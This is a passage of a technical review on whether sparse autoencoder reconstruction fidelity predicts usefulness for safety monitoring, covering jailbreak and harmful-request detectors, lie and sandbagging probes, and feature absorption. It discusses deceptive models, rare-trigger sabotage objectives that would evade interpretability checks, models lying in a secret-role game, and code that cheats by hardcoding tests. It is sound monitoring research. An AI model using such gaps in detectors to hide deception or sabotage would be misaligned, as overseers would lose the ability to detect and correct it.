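Fidelity on ordinary text may also overstate fidelity on the inputs that worry safety teams. According to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), inputs unlike the usual data often have larger reconstruction errors and activate more latents. Jailbreaks are plausibly such inputs. An unusually large error on one input is therefore a useful warning not to rely on the SAE there.

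### What the error consists of

The earlier estimate that a probe's score would move by only 0.7 assumed that errors point in random directions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reviews some early evidence against this. Wes Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more than random vectors at the same distance from the original activation did, and he called the SAE errors pathological.

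Later researchers replaced the random vectors with steps in the direction from one real activation to another, and the difference disappeared. This is probably because random noise falls mostly in directions the model hardly uses, while SAE errors fall in directions along which real activations vary. If so, SAE errors are no worse than other realistic changes, but 0.7 is probably too optimistic for a concept the model uses.

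Engels and colleagues then studied the error in several hundred SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map to predict the error from the activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, whereas it would explain none if the error were pure noise. The error is probably predictable because each SAE consistently misses certain directions, which may correspond to concepts for which it has no latents.

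Wider SAEs left less of this linear error. With L0 fixed, the remaining error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs grew. A better method of choosing the active latents reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Larger SAEs also had their highest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

If these trends continue, widening the dictionary alone will never reduce FVU to 0.0009. This is an extrapolation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has derived such limits from the theory of how networks pack many features into few dimensions.

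The nonlinear error matters because it affects the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. An SAE trained on the nonlinear part also reconstructed its target less accurately than one trained on the linear part, with an FVU of 0.59 compared with 0.54, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability.

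O'Neill and colleagues repeated much of this analysis with SAEs trained only on medical questions and answers. These explained roughly 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs at the same sparsity, and left less linear error. This supports the idea that linear error is largely made up of concepts the SAE hasn't learned. The evidence doesn't establish their further conclusion that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features it needs for such a domain. Their training set had only about 50 million tokens, so a concept could be too rare to learn even within medicine, and the nonlinear error remained.

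### Does assurance require high fidelity?

The strongest practical demand for fidelity comes from people who want assurance, meaning good grounds for saying that a model has no dangerous objective. They worry that such an objective could be represented in the part of the activation that an SAE doesn't explain, so they want the tool to leave almost nothing out.

The unexplained part can matter even when the reconstruction error is low. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that a component with little variance can have a large effect on behaviour, and in the margin example all the information about harm was in 0.09% of the variance.

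But a better average score wouldn't provide assurance. Suppose a model turns to sabotage only after a trigger that appears on 1 token in a million, and that the relevant signal carries 0.09% of the variance on those tokens. Dropping the signal would add less than one billionth to the FVU, which is too small for any evaluation to detect or any training run to correct. Assurance would require a limit on the error for every input, small enough to preserve the margin of whatever probe could reveal the objective, and nobody can calculate that margin for an objective they don't know about.

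Perfect reconstruction would guarantee that the latents contain the information about the objective, but a person would still have to recognise it. The problem is worse for NLAs, because a simple relabelling can make the text false without changing the reconstruction score.

Examining the error is more promising than waiting for SAEs that have none. An activation is exactly the sum of its reconstruction and the error, so an analyst can keep both. If a probe trained on the error alone can detect deception, the SAE has missed something important, whatever its FVU. Koriagin and colleagues' second SAE turned part of an error into latents that people can inspect. Unlike FVU, both methods give information about what is missing, but neither can show that nothing dangerous remains.

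Linear probes are the clearest evidence that a tool can be useful without any reconstruction fidelity. A probe reduces an activation's thousands of numbers to one and doesn't reconstruct it. In the margin example, a reconstruction that kept only the component along w would have an FVU of 0.9991, but the probe could still detect harm perfectly from it. The reconstruction that omitted only that component had an FVU of 0.0009, and the probe couldn't detect harm from it at all.

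Probes also do well in practice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results in several uses where SAEs had at first looked promising. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and called them simple and boring but effective.

This shows that someone who wants to detect a known kind of harm can ignore fidelity. It doesn't refute the assurance argument, because probes need labels and so can't be used to search for an objective that nobody has thought of.

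*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that neither behavioural tests nor interpretability can establish that a model is safe, partly because even the best interpretability tools have errors. The post is answering the common argument that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour but not its internal processes, so only interpretability can establish safety. Nanda instead favours a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. A modest FVU is no reason to reject a tool from such a portfolio if the tool catches problems that the other methods miss.

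## Whether good reconstruction means the right features were found

A low average error guarantees little by itself, but it could still be evidence of something more useful. Many researchers hope that an SAE which copies activations accurately, with only a few latents active at a time, has found the concepts the language model itself uses. A safety team could then watch or change those concepts directly. The hope depends on four premises:

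- Each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions, one for each concept the model is using.
- No other set of directions reconstructs the activations as well with so few latents.
- Training finds the model's directions, including those for rare concepts.
- An SAE that has found them is more useful than one that hasn't.

### Different latents, same reconstruction

Uniqueness fails even in two dimensions. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). Then

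(1.6, 0.8) = 1.6a + 0.8b = a + c

Both versions are exact and use two latents, but a person reading the latents would infer concept b from one version and concept c from the other.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this problem is unavoidable for some dictionaries. Whatever encoder the SAE uses, another is equally accurate but activates different latents on some inputs. They also give four conditions under which independent training runs should arrive at nearly the same latents, and low reconstruction error is only one of them. The data must also cover the activations densely enough, concepts that occur together must have clearly different directions, and concepts must occur in varied combinations.

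Even a perfect reconstruction score doesn't show that the right features were found if those features always occur together. For example, if a model only ever represented flattery and dishonesty together, a single latent for their sum would reconstruct both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such a pair without further assumptions.

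Comparing SAEs from different training runs is a practical check, because if their dictionaries differ, they can't both have found the model's concepts. But SAEs with matching dictionaries may still share an error, and the training objective causes one such error.

### Feature absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activation for "snake" is s and the activation for "short" is s + t. Two dictionaries can reconstruct them:

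| Word | Activation | Faithful dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake | s | "starts with S" at 1 | "starts with S" at 1 |
| short | s + t | "starts with S" at 1 and "short" at 1 | "short" at 1.41 |

In the last column, the "short" latent points along (s + t)/√2, so a strength of √2 rebuilds the whole activation. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. Absorption uses one latent instead of two on "short" and lowers the sum of strengths from 2 to 1.41, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. However, the general latent is now inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S.

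Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and first produced it with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the latent for the general feature kept the right direction but did not activate whenever the specific feature was present. The general feature was active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so the latent missed a fifth of the inputs containing the general feature.

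The same thing happens in language models. One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that appears to detect words starting with S, but it is inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active and supplies the S direction instead. When Chanin and colleagues removed that direction from the "short" latent, the latent had little effect on the model's spelling of the word. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Some changes that improve an SAE's tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity therefore make its general latents less reliable.

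Better optimisation won't solve this. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies an idealised SAE with a perfect encoder and the original sparsity penalty, and shows that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another one is. The faithful dictionary contains such a latent, because "short" is active only when "starts with S" is, so it is not optimal in this setting.

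An SAE could likewise have a "deception" latent that doesn't activate on one kind of deception because a more specific latent has absorbed it. Someone monitoring only the "deception" latent would miss that kind of deception.

### One latent for every activation

An SAE with unlimited latents, which Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues use as an objection to the sparsity–fidelity frontier, takes absorption to its extreme. Consider the activation (3, 4). Two latents along the axes reconstruct it with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single latent pointing along (0.6, 0.8) does it with a strength of 5. This holds generally, because the length of a sum of vectors can't exceed the sum of their lengths:

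‖x‖ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + …

for any strengths z that rebuild x from directions of length 1. A latent dedicated to one activation therefore gives the lowest possible L0 and the lowest possible penalty, with no error.

Dorrell shows that the training objective pushes SAEs towards this case, since widening the dictionary makes the latents more specific until each direction in the data has its own. Such an SAE is a lookup table, in which the one active latent identifies the activation but not what it has in common with others, which a person would need to know to interpret it.

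Real SAEs show a mild version of this. A small SAE may have a single latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one has separate latents for base64 digits and letters. The larger SAE reconstructs better, but its concepts aren't obviously closer to the model's own.

### Recovery on synthetic data

Researchers can measure how many true features an SAE finds if they build the activations from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors of 100 numbers, each vector the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors: TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs), JumpReLU (the threshold design used in Gemma Scope) and Matryoshka. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They then compared each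 true direction with its nearest latent.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3 of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

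They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four designs had about the same fidelity, explaining about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

A score of 71% is not especially good here, because the true features would reconstruct this data exactly. The missing 29% was a sign that something was wrong. For a real language model, though, nobody knows the best attainable score.

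Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic test, which Chanin later used to audit benchmark scores. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature occurs only with its parent. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The benchmark measures recovery in two ways:

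- **Direction match** pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the pairs agree as well as possible, then averages the cosines between them.
- **Firing match** treats each latent as a detector for the feature nearest to it and calculates the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

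Absorption shows why both are necessary. In the experiment with four artificial features, the general latent had a perfect direction match, but its recall was 80%. With 100% precision, that gives an F1 score of 0.89.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best on both measures, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what remains of the activation, reconstructed activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features less well. It apparently reduced its error by using accidental overlaps between directions. No SAE had an average F1 above about 0.88, whereas linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974.

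Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. They measured recovery by the average cosine between each true feature and its nearest latent. With 20 active latents, the results were:

| Design | Variance explained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

They present these figures as further evidence that high fidelity doesn't ensure recovery, and the absolute numbers support this. But the four designs rank in the same order by fidelity as by recovery. The same is true with 100 active latents, except for a near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. A developer who chose among these SAEs by variance explained would therefore have chosen well.

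Matryoshka SAEs came last on recovery in one of the two papers and first in the other. Differences in training may explain this, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a loss term that reduces the number of permanently inactive latents. These conflicting results mean that the link between fidelity and recovery depends on which designs, and which versions of them, a study includes.

### Random baselines on real models

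For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when training can't choose its features freely. They built three baselines. The frozen decoder fixes the latents' directions at random values. The frozen encoder fixes at random the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

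The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing results are RAVEL scores.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
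| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A language model could also describe the soft-frozen latents almost as accurately as the trained ones (0.88 versus 0.90). The soft-frozen SAE reconstructed about as well as a fully trained SAE of the original ReLU design, so a newer design can match an older one on fidelity even when its directions have moved only a limited distance from their random starting points.

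The paper's conclusion that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In 30 comparisons across two models, the trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained every time, on probing 21 times and on editing 20 times. The editing scores at the other two layers tested are also uninformative, because every SAE, trained or not, scored around 0.5, roughly what an intervention that does nothing would score.

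The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still align a direction with a concept far more closely than chance would.

The fully frozen baselines don't have this loophole, but their probing accuracy is still surprisingly high. This is probably because, with 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

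The comparison between soft-frozen SAEs with different limits is the most informative about whether fidelity can stand in for usefulness. Tightening the restriction on learning by raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered variance explained from 0.785 to 0.691. Probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so much of the loss in fidelity made little difference to the tasks.

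### SAEs on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. These randomised models have learned nothing about text. As a control, they also fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same word appeared again.

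To score each latent, a language model wrote a description of it and then tried to use that description to tell correctly highlighted examples from incorrect ones. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Variance explained was also often similar for trained and random models and far lower for the control. The gap in description scores between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier Anthropic study had found a clear difference in one-layer models. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison because a random model predicts badly whether or not its activations are replaced.

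One possible explanation is that the structure comes from the text. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of different directions with the same sparse strengths z. A layer with random weights would therefore pass on much of the sparse structure it receives. The control suggests that good reconstruction is some evidence of sparse structure, as the hoped-for link to the model's concepts requires, but the structure may have nothing to do with what the model has learned.

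Heap and colleagues did find differences between SAE latents from trained and random models. Latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, such as the word "small". In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents still had accurate descriptions. Deception is presumably a more abstract concept of this kind. Neither variance explained nor the average description score showed this difference between trained and random models.

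### Do the true features matter?

Synthetic activations may not resemble real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, because their synthetic features are independent. That isn't certain, because their features are also unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.3, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. TopK's advantage on the synthetic data also didn't appear on Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

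Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend such tests as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, and that some concepts may not be single directions. Their results are better evidence that reconstruction and feature recovery can diverge than evidence of how often they do.

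Language models may also have no single correct list of features. Chanin and colleagues describe work in which a second SAE, trained on the latents of the first, split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Neither the Einstein latent nor its parts are obviously the true features, and a user may reasonably prefer whichever suits the task.

A tool can be useful without matching the model's own concepts. For example, several latents together may represent a concept that none of them represents alone. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents work only in groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs. They also tested classifiers that use five latents, and the best baseline came within 3–8% of the trained SAE.

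How much this matters depends on how the latent is used. A team that has tested a latent on labelled examples like those seen in practice can rely on the measured accuracy, whether or not the latent corresponds to a true feature. It is much riskier to treat an inactive "deception" latent as evidence that a model is being honest, because the latent would have to cover every form of deception, and absorption can leave gaps in that coverage without reducing reconstruction fidelity.

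## Detecting harmful intent and deception

Google DeepMind tested SAE detectors on harmful requests, with disappointing results. The team had expected a detector built from a few of the model's own concepts to ignore accidental quirks of its training data. The experiment also produced the most direct measurement available of how much an imperfect reconstruction reduces a detector's performance.

### Harmful requests and unseen jailbreaks

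Smith and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a collection of prompts for testing chatbots' safeguards, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They disguised some harmful requests with four jailbreaks, such as asking the model to act out the instructions as a character in a television show. They also made some harmful prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They labeled a disguised request as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

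For the test on unfamiliar data, the team switched to other datasets and added two new jailbreaks and two new harmless disguises. The training set had 4,046 examples and the unfamiliar set had 3,850. All the detectors read layer 20 of Google's chat model Gemma 2 9B.

A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar test data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe that combined about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data.

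The SAEs may have fallen short of linear probes because their training data consisted of web text formatted as user prompts and included none of the model's replies. The team trained new SAEs on chats and fine-tuned the existing ones, which helped about equally but left about half the gap to linear probes. Neither resetting some latents before fine-tuning nor adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data made a clear difference.

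### What the reconstructions lost

A probe on a few latents can fail because the SAE has lost the information or spread it over too many latents. To find out how much was lost, Smith and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction. The table shows how far these probes' AUROC fell below that of a probe on the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar data |
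|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction barely lowered the AUROC on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the AUROC fell to about 0.95, so the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from about 0.1% to 5%. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this drop. They might even have preferred the original SAE, which did worse on unfamiliar prompts, although the two SAEs' losses on familiar data are so close that the difference could be noise.

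The reconstruction error here was probably far too large for the margin bound to guarantee anything. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalised MSE of 0.21 for a Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer of the same model. The results on familiar data show that a probe can still work with an error of that size, but nobody could have predicted from the error alone that it would do worse on other data.

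Smith and colleagues conclude that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. This is likely, but their test doesn't quite prove it. They trained the probe on reconstructions of familiar prompts, so it may have relied on a cue that doesn't carry over to new data, even if the reconstructions still contained a better one. Training another probe on labelled reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

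### 113 classification tasks

Harmful intent is a single task, and the linear probe left almost no room for improvement on it. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five standard classifiers that used the activations directly, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

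When researchers compare many methods and report each side's best test score, one side can appear better by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with their "quiver of arrows" design, which imitates a practitioner choosing a method. They picked the baseline that scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. Any increase in the test score is the benefit of having SAEs available.

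With plenty of balanced data there was no benefit. The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, since an SAE loses some information, so they also tried four difficult conditions in which interpretable latents might compensate:

- few training examples, from 1,024 down to 2;
- unbalanced classes, with positive examples making up as little as 5% of the data;
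- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples;
- test data that differed from the training data, for example in language.

SAEs gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced. In the other two conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so one SAE probe was compared directly with logistic regression and did worse on average.

A latent for the phrase "living room" illustrates the problem with changed test data. Used alone, it detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and dropped the least relevant. This improved performance on two of three tasks, but by much less than the change in test data had reduced it, so accidental correlations explained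 only part of the drop.

An earlier Anthropic study found SAE probes slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting biological misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues traced such advantages partly to weak baselines. SAE probes that used only the last token of a prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt raised this to 19.6%. When the baselines could also combine information across tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

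### Do better reconstructions make better probes?

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. All the SAEs were for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and had about 16,000 latents. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant and explained little of the variation in scores. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Joshua Engels note that newer designs reconstruct better at a given sparsity and conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

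Of the results on detection, this one comes closest to trial-level evidence, because the model, layer and dictionary size stay the same and the detection score is an average over many tasks. But the researchers plotted performance against publication date, and newer designs aren't always more faithful. The newest of the eight designs, the Matryoshka SAE, reconstructed poorly in the synthetic tests described earlier. The researchers also took each design's best result across several sparsity levels instead of comparing designs at the same L0. With only eight designs, they could easily have missed a moderate link between fidelity and detection.

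In the paper's comparisons among Gemma Scope SAEs of a single design, those with more active latents made better probes. Dictionary size hardly mattered, and SAEs with a million latents did no better than those with 16,000. Increasing either number normally improves reconstruction, so the extra active latents may have helped for a reason other than fidelity, such as giving the probe more latents to choose from on each prompt.

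Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, compare SAEs at matched L0. They replace a trained SAE's fixed activation function with an adjustable ratio of two polynomials, then briefly retrain the SAE. For ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents on the small model Pythia-160m, this cut the squared error by 25% to 63%, with larger gains for less sparse SAEs. But on eight classification tasks, probes that used the whole dictionary were 93.71% accurate with the new SAE and 93.69% accurate with the old one.

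That is one trial with a large effect on fidelity and almost none on detection. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe with access to every latent may already have been scoring near the maximum. Yin and colleagues ran the test only to check that their method did no damage, and none of the tasks concerned safety.

### Would an ideal SAE win?

A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post raised a more basic objection. Even an SAE that found every feature the model represents at some layer, with no reconstruction error, could lose to the baselines in this comparison. Yet it would be extremely valuable for working out how the model computes its answers.

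The experiments use the same layer for every task, and the model may not represent the relevant concept as a direction at that layer, or at any layer. For example, a model probably doesn't always represent whether the second half of a prompt follows from the first. Other concepts may combine too many simpler ones for a probe limited to 16 latents to capture. Ordinary classifiers can still do reasonably well in these cases by adding up many weak clues. A poor result for an SAE probe may therefore have nothing to do with the SAE's quality, in which case improving its fidelity wouldn't help.

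According to the reply in the discussion, the results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for discovering unknown features. But SAEs would be much less useful in practice if the concepts they faithfully captured from the model weren't the ones people needed. Trying several layers would be fairer, according to the same reply, but probably wouldn't make a big difference. Kantamneni and colleagues concede in their paper that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues became less confident too. They point out that a good SAE may have latents for accidental cues as well as for the real signal, and that nothing in particular would make a sparse probe favor the real signal.

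The objection is convincing for probes that can use only a few latents, but it doesn't apply to probes on reconstructions. An SAE with no error would return the original activation, so the loss of 0.048 AUROC on unfamiliar prompts must come from imperfect reconstruction. The loss would disappear if the error reached zero, but it might not shrink steadily as the error falls.

### Detecting lies

A harmful request usually contains evidence of its purpose, but a lie can read exactly like an honest answer. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared linear probes with SAE probes on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues report that the linear probes also performed better on this task.

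In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found less difference. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. All the probes used the same layer of Gemma-2-27B, reading either its activations or the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE. The last two columns give a rough upper limit, using probes that were trained on labelled examples of the kind of lie they were tested on and that read the model's state after a follow-up question asking whether its answer was deceptive.

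| What the model lies about | Activations | SAE latents | Upper limit, activations | Upper limit, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to hazardous science questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

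An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Where the probe on the activations does no better than guessing, the SAE has no useful signal to lose, so most of the first two columns don't show whether fidelity matters. The upper limits are more informative because those probes find a signal and the SAE latents preserve nearly all of it. This fits the DeepMind result that reconstruction lowers probe performance only slightly when the training and test data are alike. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the small differences in the table may be chance.

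Someone without labelled examples of lies might instead look for latents whose existing descriptions suggest deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such latents with a game in which the model has a secret role and is likely to lose if it reveals that role. All 38 models tested lied at least once. Gemma Scope latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

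Feature absorption or inaccurate labels could produce such gaps. A model playing a part in a game may also not represent its answer as deception. The study can't separate these explanations, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings, which rest on 2 to 30 games per model, preliminary. The study is still a practical example of how an inactive "deception" latent can mislead.

They had more success without labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and the overall pattern of SAE activity differed depending on whether it made the trade or refused. However, the latents that differed most concerned order quantities, securities regulation and executing trades. These latents may distinguish text about making a trade from text about declining one, rather than detect dishonesty. The evidence also consists of plots and doesn't include a detector's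 accuracy on new prompts.

### Where SAEs helped

SAEs were better at exposing flaws in the data used to train detectors. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the detectors. The correction probably helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts.

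Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation could distinguish the two because the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. Another latent, which responded to ungrammatical sentences, did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labeled for grammaticality. A majority vote of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabeled sentences, the latent did considerably better than a logistic regression trained on the dataset.

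The researchers later found both flaws with ordinary probes, for example by running one over a large collection of text and looking at the tokens that scored highest. The SAE was still quicker, because the tools for reading its latents already existed. Kantamneni and Engels also suspect that an ordinary probe would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest cue. Average fidelity probably matters little here, because the investigator needs only one recognisable latent for the flaw.

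The best result for SAE detectors comes from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese company. Because real customers' details couldn't be used for training for privacy reasons, the detectors were trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones. Probes on SAE latents found more of the personal information in real messages than probes on activations did, even activation probes that combined information across tokens. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

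This is the company's own account of its product, but it includes unfavourable results. DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when partial matches counted. On English-only data, the SAE probes didn't outperform the activation probes.

Goodfire gives several possible reasons why its results differ from earlier ones, including a larger shift between training and real data, the use of Japanese, and a task that labels individual tokens instead of whole prompts. It also suggests that its SAE generalised better because its dictionary was fairly small, with only eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. If that is right, the SAE benefited from a choice that normally makes reconstruction worse. The detector doesn't use the decoder, so it never computes a reconstruction.

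### Keeping the right part of the activation

Lower fidelity can also help by removing accidental cues. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows this with principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For any fixed number of components, those with the most variance reconstruct the data with the lowest squared error, so choosing components by variance is the same as choosing them by fidelity.

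Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other kinds of deception, using datasets from Apollo's study. The other kinds included sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and a simulated insider trader's reports. Probes on the complete activations had an AUROC of 0.606 for sandbagging and 0.706 for the trader's reports. A search guided by labelled test examples found sets of about 15 components that raised these figures to 0.832 and 0.929. Sets of the same size chosen by variance did far worse.

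The search used the test labels, so its result is an upper limit on what choosing components can achieve. But the researchers also had a language model judge, from descriptions of the components alone, which ones would carry over to new situations. The 19 it picked scored 0.881 and 0.662, again well above the 19 with the most variance. The search's selection and the language model's selection both outperformed the complete activations, which have perfect fidelity.

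The paper also includes the kind of control that the DeepMind test lacked. Probes trained on labelled examples of each target, using the 100 components with the most variance, reached AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950. The components therefore contained the information, and the original probes had learned the wrong direction. The study covers one model and one training dataset, and its components are not SAE latents.

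A team that already has a probe can measure fidelity along the probe's direction by splitting the probe's score into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error. Tiwari and colleagues calculated both parts for a probe in Qwen3-8B that distinguishes correct code from code that cheats by hardcoding the answers to visible tests. The probe's margin was 3.84 on the original activations, of which the reconstruction supplied 1.00 (26%) and the error 2.84. Removing the 50 latents that best accounted for the probe's score changed 32.7% of its decisions on the reconstructions, but only 2.1% on the original activations.

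A smaller margin doesn't always mean worse detection, because shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change their order. A refitted probe might also recover some of the loss. Still, the calculation takes little effort and can show that the SAE's latents don't capture most of what the probe uses, which an average over all directions can't show.

In these studies, average fidelity poorly predicted which SAE would make the better detector, but no study tested enough designs at matched L0 to rule out a moderate link. A safety team choosing between SAEs would learn more by training its own probe on each SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much AUROC the probe loses on unfamiliar prompts.

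## Steering model behaviour

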